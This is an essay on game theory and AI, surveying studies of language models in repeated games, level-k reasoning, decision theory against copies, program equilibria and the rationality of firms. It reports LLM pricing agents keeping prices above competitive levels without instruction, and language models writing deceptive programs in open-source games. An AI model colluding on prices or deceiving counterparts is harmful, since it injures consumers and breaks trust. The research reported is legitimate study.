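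In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that defected once and then cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This could be equilibrium play, because the game had a known length of ten rounds. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players should defect. The same is then true of the ninth round, and so on back to the first. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. The backward argument applies even if the defection was a mistake, so a player following it would have kept defecting. GPT-4 may have been following something closer to a rule of punishing deliberate betrayal.

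In the coordination game, traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose each gets 2 if they go together to their own favourite, 1 if they go together to the other's, and nothing if they go separately. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which earns each an average of 1.5 per round. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, which would earn it an average of only 1 per round with these payoffs.

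GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When they made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns in round 6. GPT-4 could therefore form accurate beliefs about the other player, but it didn't choose a best response to those beliefs until the prompt made it state them first.

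Later models differed widely on this game. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that by the end of repeated play, Llama 3.1 (405B) still mostly failed to coordinate, while Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly.

### How many steps do models take?

We can infer a player's level from a move only if each level leads to a different move. Suppose two players each demand some of ten items and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player demands 6, a level-1 player demands the remaining 4, and a level-2 player demands 6 in response. So someone who demands 6 could be at level 0, 2 or 4.

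*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games that avoid this problem. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each requests between 1 and 20 points. Players get the points they request, plus a bonus of 10 if their request is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. If level 0 requests 20, levels 1 to 9 request 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that just kept subtracting 3 would get level 4 wrong.

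The researchers told four models how deeply their opponents reasoned, from level 0 to level 9, and checked whether each model played exactly one level higher. Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one level of the correct answer at least 91% of the time. It calculated each best response correctly but usually stopped one step too soon.

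In a second condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Their accuracy was between 80% and 91% in one game and below 3% in another. Models did better when their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. These results suggest that current models can work through far more steps than people usually do, but we can't tell from them how many steps a model will take when nobody specifies the opponent's level.

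Teo tested models without that help. Smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family played a public goods game in groups of four. As in Abels and colleagues' game, each token a player contributed returned only 0.4 tokens to that player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they didn't cut back when told a round was the last.

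Teo concludes that the models recall a level of play that suits the type of game and don't work out what to do in the particular game. This may be true of Qwen 2.5, but it doesn't seem to hold for language models in general. In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that Teo cites, covering 25 models and 38 games, cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end.

### Prices above the competitive level

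Regulators worry that AI systems will keep prices high without any agreement between the companies that use them. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that this could happen in a simulated market where programs set prices using Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns from experience how much each price will earn in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price, and to respond to price cuts with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models, by contrast, need no extra training for a particular market.

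Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the same task. Two copies each set one firm's price for 300 periods, seeing both firms' past prices but only their own sales. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other firm. Both copies soon charged more than the one-round equilibrium price. Their combined profits came close to the highest possible with one version of the prompt. Prices were lower, but still above the equilibrium, with another version that pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In a later test with GPT-5.2, prices settled about halfway between the equilibrium and the price a monopolist would charge for both products.

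The table gives profits per period when each unit costs 1 to produce. The middle row follows from the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 34 | 34 |
| First firm charges 1.66, second 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 (one-round equilibrium) | 22 | 22 |

In a single round, a firm whose competitor charges 1.92 does best by undercutting it. But suppose both firms plan to charge 1.92 until one of them undercuts, and 1.47 forever after. A firm that undercuts gains about 7 once and loses about 11 in every later period. If it gives the next period at least 39% as much weight as the current one, it does better to keep its price at 1.92. Charging 1.92 is then part of an equilibrium of the repeated game, as cooperation was in Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

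High prices alone are weak evidence that the models are playing this equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on how each firm would respond to a price cut, which we never observe if nobody cuts. Two programs that ignored each other and always charged 1.92 would produce the same prices, though either could earn more by undercutting. The models may also have failed to discover that undercutting is more profitable. With the first prompt, some of them charged more than a monopolist would, which lowered their profits.

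Fish and colleagues therefore looked for signs of punishment. When one firm lowered its price by 1, the other lowered its own in the next period by an average of about 0.10 with the first prompt and about 0.02 with the second. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the average response seems too weak to deter a firm from cutting its price. If one firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, the other would come down only to about 1.87, even allowing for the tendency of prices to stay near their previous level. The first firm would then earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The models might respond more sharply to a large cut than to the small changes that produced these averages. A more direct test would be to force one firm to make a large cut and record what the other does.

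The researchers also replaced the notes that each model wrote for its next decision. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the model's next price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. This is good evidence that what a model writes about price wars affects its prices. But each effect was only about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

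Sometimes researchers put the strategy in the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2. When told to consider only the current round, the agents reached the Nash equilibrium, in which two agents each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. When told instead that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised to punish anyone who took advantage, they cut their bids, one of them to 0.1. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. Like Kang's experiment, this tests whether models can carry out a plan they are given.

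### An audit of 1,855 games

In March 2026 Pechon-Elkins and Chun published estimates of λ for seven language models as a measure of the models' strategic sophistication. They later withdrew many of the results after checking them against the original transcripts. Their account, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), illustrates how easily such measurements go wrong.

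In one of the games, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns 3. Players can also challenge each other's claims. A challenger who catches a bluff takes 4 from the bluffer, while one who makes a false accusation loses 2 to the other player. But the formula for estimating λ used different payoffs, in which players earned the value they claimed plus 2 for an unchallenged bluff. The estimates therefore measured how closely the models' choices followed these payoffs instead of the game's. The corrected paper keeps this formula but no longer treats λ as a measure of rationality.

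The original paper also had the wrong equilibrium. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, challenging it earns 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, so a player is indifferent about challenging when p is one third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated for the corrected version, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do. Players with a 1, 2 or 3 should therefore bluff two thirds of the time overall, not 34% as in the original paper.

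Invalid answers distorted the results even more. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software then filled in a default move without warning. In the bluffing game, it did this for 99.5% of the answers from the model Kimi K2. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, so Kimi K2 seemed to be defecting shrewdly while other models cooperated. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer looked perfectly rational.

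λ could be misleading even when the answers were valid. The other models cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, yet the estimate of λ for all of them was zero, which is supposed to indicate random play.

The prompt's wording affected how often some models bluffed, but not others. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers with the original prompt, and on 65% to 67% when the researchers described the same payoffs more formally or more briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% with every version. The first paper had reported no bluffing with the new wordings because of another software error. Each model played each version only ten times, and only the original used the word "bluff", so we can't tell which difference in the prompts changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour.

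Finally, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared how well different theories predicted choices in games they had set aside. For every model with reliable data, a fixed bluffing rate predicted choices at least as well as the equilibrium or the quantal response formula. Three models bluffed at close to the equilibrium's overall rate, but with the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku bluffed on 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, although in equilibrium it would never bluff with a 3. Someone who compared only the overall rates might have concluded that Haiku was playing the equilibrium.

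### Familiar games and new ones

Language models train on a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma and other standard games. A model that defects may have calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff, or it may have recognised the game and repeated the textbook answer. Both explanations predict the same moves in the textbook game but different moves once we change it.

A model might still recognise the pattern of payoffs when neutral labels, such as Akata and colleagues' F and J, replace the story about prisoners. A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose we lower the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 1.5 and raise the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 1.2. Cooperating now earns 2 instead of 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and 1.2 instead of 1 if the other defects. A model that still defects is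 probably relying on memory. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the standard strategy after changes like this had moved the equilibrium. They also cite a 2026 study by Nie and colleagues in which models did much worse on randomly generated payoff tables than on games with well-known names.

A language model may play worse on new games because they are harder, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that its earlier success came from memory. Random payoff tables, for example, often have equilibria in which players must randomise. A fair comparison needs new games that take about as much calculation as the old ones.

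Success in a newly invented game is easier to interpret because the models can't have memorised the answers. In Zhang and Sarkar's new ring game, three of the four models found the right move in 71% to 87% of trials when they were given the opponent's level. They may have learned to respond step by step from similar games, but the method also works with unfamiliar payoffs, which is what we need to predict play. This evidence comes from games with simple rules and stated payoffs, whereas a model negotiating a contract would first have to work out the rules and payoffs.

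### Playing against a copy

In Vidler and Walsh's rock-paper-scissors games, two copies of GPT-4o-mini tied 64% of the time, compared with 33% for players who choose each move equally often. The copies tied so often because they shared a bias towards rock. If each copy had drawn its move separately, using the frequencies observed with each prompt, they would also have tied about 64% of the time. The ties therefore don't show that the copies coordinated, although copies of one model may still violate the assumption of independent choices.

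Different models can share such tendencies too. In a word game from the audit, two players started with different words and tried to say the same new word at the same time. In the 264 games where every answer was usable, 63% of pairs matched in the first round.

As we saw, if two players' choices match with probability above three quarters, those who cooperate in our prisoner's dilemma earn more than those who defect. But whether a player should use this fact depends on what it already knows. Suppose a developer has released one of two models, with equal probability. One cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10%. Two copies of the released model play each other, each drawing its move independently. If we see one copy cooperate, the other cooperates with probability 0.82. On average, copies that cooperate earn 1.64 and copies that defect earn 1.36. But a copy that knows it is the cooperative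 model expects its opponent to cooperate 90% of the time whatever it does, so it would expect to earn 1.8 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting.

Two decision theories treat such correlations differently. Evidential decision theory ranks options by the outcomes to expect given that the agent chooses them, so an agent should count its choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Causal decision theory ranks options only by what choosing them would cause, so the agent should ignore the correlation. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000,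 so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open box always adds $1,000. A prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure, and cooperating corresponds to taking one box.

### What do trained systems do in Newcomb-like problems?

In 2021 James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied this question for reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the problems they studied, the outcome can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action, for example when a predictor knows the policy. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy, and that in some problems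 it can't settle on any policy.

Suppose, for example, that a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and each independently cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 2p on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Whatever p is, the learner will find that defecting earns 1 more. It therefore can't settle on cooperation, even though each copy would earn 2 if both always cooperated and only 1 if both always defected.

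If the copies also shared their random draws, they would always make the same move. Cooperating would earn 2 per round and defecting 1, so the same learning method would lead to cooperation. The learner doesn't need to follow either decision theory for this to happen. What it learns depends on whether choices are correlated in this way during training.

Language models can also learn about these problems from what philosophers have written. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and tested models from several developers. Some questions had an uncontroversial answer, while others asked for a view on matters decision theorists disagree about. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones, and their views were consistent across different types of question. These results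 are evidence about what models say, and the experiments on stated values found that a model may not act as it says.

In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested behaviour more directly by telling models in a repeated public goods game that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. This changed how much the models cooperated. The models may have been taking the correlation between copies into account, or they may just have reacted to the wording. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell a model how often copies had made the same choice in earlier games. In our prisoner's dilemma, if a model that follows evidential decision theory has no better evidence about what its copy will do, it should switch from defecting to cooperating when that figure passes three quarters, while a model that follows causal decision theory should defect whatever the figure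 is.

### Players that can read each other's code

Cooperation in a single round can be an equilibrium, even by the causal theory's standards, if the players act through programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both players then get 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of equilibrium a program equilibrium in 2004.

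Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), and found both cooperative and deceptive ones. The programs themselves play the games, and their few lines of code determine every move. An opponent would learn much less about a language model's next move from reading its weights.

Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one extra space in the code would lead both players to defect. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but if the opponent does the same, neither will ever finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a solution in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain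 always cooperates, and every program before it copies that move.

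## If the assumptions nearly hold, do the conclusions nearly hold?

No trained system or company meets the assumptions of these theorems exactly. Language models choose with some randomness, companies misjudge their profits, and hardly anything is common knowledge. To apply a theorem, we need a conclusion that still holds when the assumptions are slightly wrong. The economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), accepted that all theories rest on assumptions that are "not quite true". He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and held that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. The statement of a theorem usually doesn't show which assumptions are crucial, so we have to work that out case by case.

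### Zero-sum games

In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching to another strategy. If ε is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) note in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* that if our estimate of every payoff is within ε/2 of the true value, any exact equilibrium we calculate from those estimates is an ε-equilibrium of the true game.

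In a two-player zero-sum game, an approximate equilibrium gives nearly the same payoffs as an exact one. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value v. One player, Row, has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the other player, Column, does, and Column has a strategy that holds Row to at most v. At an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy, including these two, so Row's average payoff must be within ε of v.

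- If u were below v − ε, Row could switch to the strategy that earns at least v and gain more than ε.
- If u were above v + ε, Column could switch to the strategy that holds Row to v. Row would lose more than ε, and Column would gain the same amount.

At an ε-equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Each player has a strategy that guarantees them at least their side of the game's value v, so the first player's expected payoff u must be within ε of v. In matching pennies, which has a value of 0, players who can each gain at most 0.02 by switching must earn between −0.02 and 0.02 per round on average.

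This result is about payoffs, and the strategies may still be far from equilibrium. If players in matching pennies won or lost only 0.01, neither could gain more than 0.02 by switching, so any two strategies would form a 0.02-equilibrium.

The players' interests don't have to be exactly opposed either. If Column's payoff is always within 0.01 of the negative of Row's, a similar argument shows that Row's payoff in any exact equilibrium is within 0.02 of v. But a prediction can fail if an assumption is far from true, as with KataGo, whose self-play had not shown how much an opponent could gain by switching strategy.

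### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Small failures matter much more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players play 100 rounds with our usual payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. If their rationality and the number of rounds are common knowledge, they reason backwards from the last round and never cooperate, so each earns 100.

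Now suppose that each player cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on always defects. They cooperate in all 100 rounds and earn 200 each. A player who instead defects for the first time in round k earns 2 in each earlier round, 3 in round k and 1 in each later round, for a total of 101 + k.

| First defection | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 102 |
| Round 50 | 151 |
| Round 99 | 200 |
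| Round 100 | 201 |
| Never | 200 |

A player can gain at most one point in total by switching, or 0.01 per round. Players who will accept 0.01 per round less than the best response would earn can therefore cooperate throughout. They could also defect throughout, since that is still an equilibrium. In a game of T rounds the shortfall is 1/T per round, so cooperation requires less tolerance in longer games.

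Roy Radner introduced this argument in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, for firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Firms that settle for nearly best responses can sustain a cartel for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms. When there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

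The argument depends on when players measure the shortfall. A player who reconsiders in round 100 can gain a full point by defecting in the only round left. Mailath and colleagues show that if players judge each choice when they make it, any tolerance below 1 brings back defection in every round. Radner also considered players who look at their average payoff over the remaining rounds. With a tolerance of 0.1, these players can cooperate for 91 rounds, because one point spread over at least ten rounds is at most 0.1 per round. They must defect in the last nine.

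The right way to measure how nearly a trained system meets the assumptions may depend on how it was trained. If a program scores whole games, a model that never defects scores 200 instead of the 201 it would get by defecting in the last round, and training will do little to change it. If the program scores each move by its immediate payoff, cooperating in the last round scores 2 instead of 3.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) changes a different assumption. Its players must follow the punishing strategy with the same probability at every point, so they can't abandon it only in the last round. The paper derives a condition under which full cooperation is then an equilibrium, and our payoffs meet it in any game of at least three rounds.

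Cooperating also makes sense when the other player punishes defection and plans to start defecting at some unknown round. Waiting until the last round to defect earns at most 2 points less than the best response, while defecting in round 1 earns 99 less if the other player would never have defected first. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, took this point from Radner's later work and tested it on students. They kept the overall stakes and the 60-second length of play fixed, and varied the number of rounds. With one round, pairs almost never cooperated. With eight, they cooperated about 30% of the time, and with 60 they came close to the rate for players who could switch at any moment, where the median was about 90% for most payoffs. We would expect this if people tolerate small losses, because the gain from defecting in one short round is a small share of the total.

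### Small doubts about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains cooperation without assuming that anyone settles for less than a best response. In its model, Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Otherwise, Row is rational. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is rational, and both defect from then on. So a rational Row has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and Column has a reason to cooperate in case Row really can play nothing else. With 100 rounds left and q = 0.1, Column can expect at least 9 points more from cooperating until Row defects than from constant mutual defection, because there is a 10% chance of gaining 100 points and the most Column can lose is 1.

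Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on q but not on the length of the game. With our payoffs and q = 0.1, both players cooperate until at most 83 rounds remain, excluding equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium. This guarantees only 17 rounds of cooperation in a game of 100, but 917 in a game of 1,000. Defection may start later than this, because the limit is loose.

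The doubt can be more remote than this. Suppose Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column will pretend to be deceived because both benefit.

Some doubts make no difference, though. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether Column prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting Row in a single round. Row will certainly defect in the last round, so even a Column who likes mutual cooperation can't get it then, and the backward argument for defecting in every round still holds. If both players have such doubts about each other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

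Experiments with people fit the reputation model only roughly. Friedman and Oprea report that in ten-round games, most experienced subjects cooperated early on, began to defect around round five and rarely cooperated after round eight. But in a 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, cooperation declined fairly steadily instead of falling abruptly as the model predicts, and some people still cooperated in the last round.

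Language models vary more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told models they would play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and did so 57% of the time in round 10.

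Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues describe. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, to which the best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Some of the other programs always defected, which may account for much of the decline in Claude's cooperation, since Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. Still, Claude cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which can't be a best response if it cared only about its own payoff.

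A small doubt about the length of the game can also allow cooperation, as Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999). In his result, the players almost always know the exact number of rounds, and they know that the others know it, and so on for many levels, but the number isn't common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that there can be a very large difference between common knowledge and very many levels of "I know that you know". In a simplified version, Row and Column each choose between a safe option, which gives 0, and a risky one. A player who chooses the risky option gains 2 if the day is special and the other player chooses it too, and otherwise loses 4. The risky option is worth choosing only if the chance of gaining 2 is more than two-thirds.

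Days are special with probability 0.49, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and only Row can see which days they are. On a special day, Row's computer automatically emails Column's, Column's replies with a confirmation, Row's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The computers send 100 messages on an average special day, so the players usually know that the day is special, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet rational players never take the risk:

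1. On an ordinary day, Row plays safe.
2. If Column receives nothing, the day is almost certainly ordinary, so Column plays safe.
3. If Row's computer sends a message and gets no reply, either the message went missing (probability 0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The message is slightly more likely to have gone missing, and in that case Column plays safe. The risky option therefore has less than an even chance of paying off, and Row plays safe.
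4. If Column's computer replies and hears nothing more, the same calculation applies, because Row may be in the position just described. Column plays safe, and the argument continues in this way however many messages arrive.

If both had common knowledge that the day was special, they could both take the risk and get 2.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It also suggests that the problem may persist when players choose whether to communicate. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that a mediator who informs both players in the same way can solve it, if messages rarely fail. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message on special days, and each message has a 1% chance of being lost. A player who receives one knows there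 is a 99% chance that the other did too. If both take the risk whenever they receive a message, this player expects a payoff of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so one message each is enough for them to coordinate, even though a hundred confirmations were not.

A little tolerance also solves the problem in the original game. Suppose Row takes the risk on every special day, and Column does so whenever a message arrives, which is a best response. Row could do better by playing safe when no reply comes, but that happens so rarely that the change would gain Row less than 0.01 per day on average. These strategies are therefore a 0.01-equilibrium, and both players average at least 0.95 per day instead of 0.

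### Small errors with large joint effects

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that small departures from rationality can have large effects on a whole economy. A firm's profit changes very little near its best price, so a firm that keeps its old price after a modest change in conditions loses hardly anything. Akerlof and Yellen called this behaviour near-rational. If many firms do it, total output and employment can change a lot.

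An agent's own loss grows with the square of its error, while the effect on others can grow in proportion to the error. Suppose an agent that errs by x loses x² and makes the others lose x in total. If the error is 0.1, the agent loses 0.01 and the others lose 0.1, ten times as much. If the error is 0.01, the agent loses only 0.0001 and the others lose 0.01, a hundred times as much. If developers train each system only on its own reward, training will do little to remove small errors, even when many systems make them and the combined harm is large.

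In a two-player zero-sum game, an error can't have this effect, because one player gains whatever the other loses. This helps explain why the conclusion about zero-sum payoffs is so robust.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Before relying on a theorem, we can change each of its assumptions slightly and work out whether the conclusion moves a little or flips. For the prediction that players defect throughout a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, the results are:

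| Small change | Must both players still defect throughout? |
|---|---|
| Each single-round payoff changes by up to 0.1 | Yes |
| Players accept 0.01 per round less, judged over the whole game | No |
| Players accept 0.01 less, judged at each move | Yes |
| One player might be playing tit-for-tat | No |
| One player might have different single-round payoffs | Yes |
| The number of rounds is not quite common knowledge | No |

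The prediction for a single round is much more robust. Defecting always raises a player's payoff by exactly 1, so a player who accepts a shortfall of 0.01 can cooperate at most 1% of the time.

Trying several versions of each change is important because a tolerance of 0.01 flips the prediction or leaves it unchanged depending on when players apply it. We also need to know how far the real system is from the assumption, because a change of 0.01 is informative only if the system is that close.

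If a small change in an assumption reverses a theorem's conclusion, we should check that assumption directly before using the theorem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first compared language models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the prediction for a game whose last round is common knowledge. They later found in an audit that the prompts had never told the models when the game would end. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know which round is the last and think the game is likely enough to continue, so the models' steady cooperation was not evidence that they had departed from equilibrium play.

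## Can a company be treated as one rational agent?

Economists who model competing companies usually give each company one set of payoffs and one set of beliefs, even though the people inside it may disagree. A company can still count as an agent if it has a procedure for turning its members' views into decisions. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List contrasts courts and expert panels, which have such procedures, with a crowd of pedestrians, which doesn't. A group with such a procedure may still make decisions that no rational person would make, even if all its members are rational.

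### Rational directors on an irrational board

Suppose the three directors of an AI company have agreed to launch a new model only if it is safe and a rival is about to launch. They then vote as follows:

| | Is the model safe? | Is a rival about to launch? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

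The board as a whole breaks the rule even though each director applies it correctly. If all the directors' answers to the two questions were independent and equally likely to be yes or no, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time.

The example adapts a court case from List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), which calls the problem the discursive dilemma. The board launches if it votes on the two questions and follows the results, but not if it votes only on the launch. So even if we knew every director's opinions, we couldn't predict the decision without knowing the voting procedure. With three conditions instead of two, each condition can win a majority even though every director opposes the conclusion.

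The contradiction can also build up over months. The board might agree in January that the model is safe, and in June that a rival is about to launch. When the board considers in September whether to launch its own model, the directors must approve a launch that most of them oppose, reverse an earlier judgement, or contradict themselves.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee consistent and complete judgements if it must work for every combination of rational opinions, give all members equal influence, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Companies can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions, for example by letting one person decide.

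### Arrow's theorem and the chief executive

Preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose three directors rank a full release, a limited release and a delay:

- Director 1: full, limited, delay.
- Director 2: limited, delay, full.
- Director 3: delay, full, limited.

The board prefers a full release to a limited one, a limited release to a delay, and a delay to a full release, each by two votes to one. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, whichever option comes last will win.

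In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a fault of majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn the members' rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B.
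- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always become the group's.

The theorem doesn't imply that boards usually have circular preferences. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting avoids such cycles if the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers options nearer to their favourite. A limited release lies between a full release and a delay, so the cycle in our example arises only because Director 3 ranks the middle option last.

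If a company's chief executive settles every question, the company's preferences are as coherent as the chief executive's. This is compatible with Arrow's theorem. Arrow ruled out dictators because he was interested in fair ways for a society to choose, and a company doesn't need to be fair in this sense. For a real company, we would need to check that one person does settle the questions that matter, and that nobody with different preferences can overrule or replace that person.

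### Groups that nobody can exploit

A group can avoid sure losses even when no single person makes its decisions. Suppose a small market has two traders, Ana and Ben, who hold 10 apples and 10 pears between them. Ana values an apple as much as 2 pears, and Ben values an apple as much as half a pear. An outsider offers to give the market one pear for one of its apples.

| How the traders divide the fruit | Does anyone sell an apple for a pear? |
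|---|---|
| Ana has 10 apples and 4 pears, Ben has 6 pears | No, because Ana wants at least 2 pears |
| Ana has 6 apples, Ben has 4 apples and 10 pears | Yes, Ben does |

In the first case, Ana would happily make the opposite trade and give a pear for an apple, but in the second nobody would. A utility function that depended only on the total amounts of fruit would imply the same trades in both cases, so no such function describes this market. Economists say the market has no representative agent. An outsider still can't get fruit from it for nothing through a series of trades, because the people whose fruit changes hands must consent to each trade, and they never accept anything worse by their own preferences.

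The same could be true of a company whose owners each have a veto. They would never accept a deal that left all of them worse off, but what they agreed to would depend on how much each owned. So even if nobody manages to exploit a company, we can't infer that it has one utility function.

### Does competition remove irrational firms?

Economists often reply that what happens inside a company doesn't matter, because companies that fail to maximise profit go out of business. Friedman's "as if" argument relied partly on this claim, which Armen Alchian had made more carefully in 1950. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving would be on that road, although nobody had chosen it for a good reason. But Alchian stressed that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the highest possible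 profit. If every firm in an industry overlooks the best method, firms using the second-best method will survive.

Later theorems show that selection doesn't always favour maximisers either. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything each time maximises their expected wealth, but leaves only a 0.6% chance that they have any money after ten rounds. Betting 20% each time maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, and makes their wealth grow by about 2% a round in the long run. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that when all investors save the same share of their wealth, markets favour those who have accurate beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. An investor with equally accurate beliefs who perfectly maximises a different utility function can still lose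 nearly everything.

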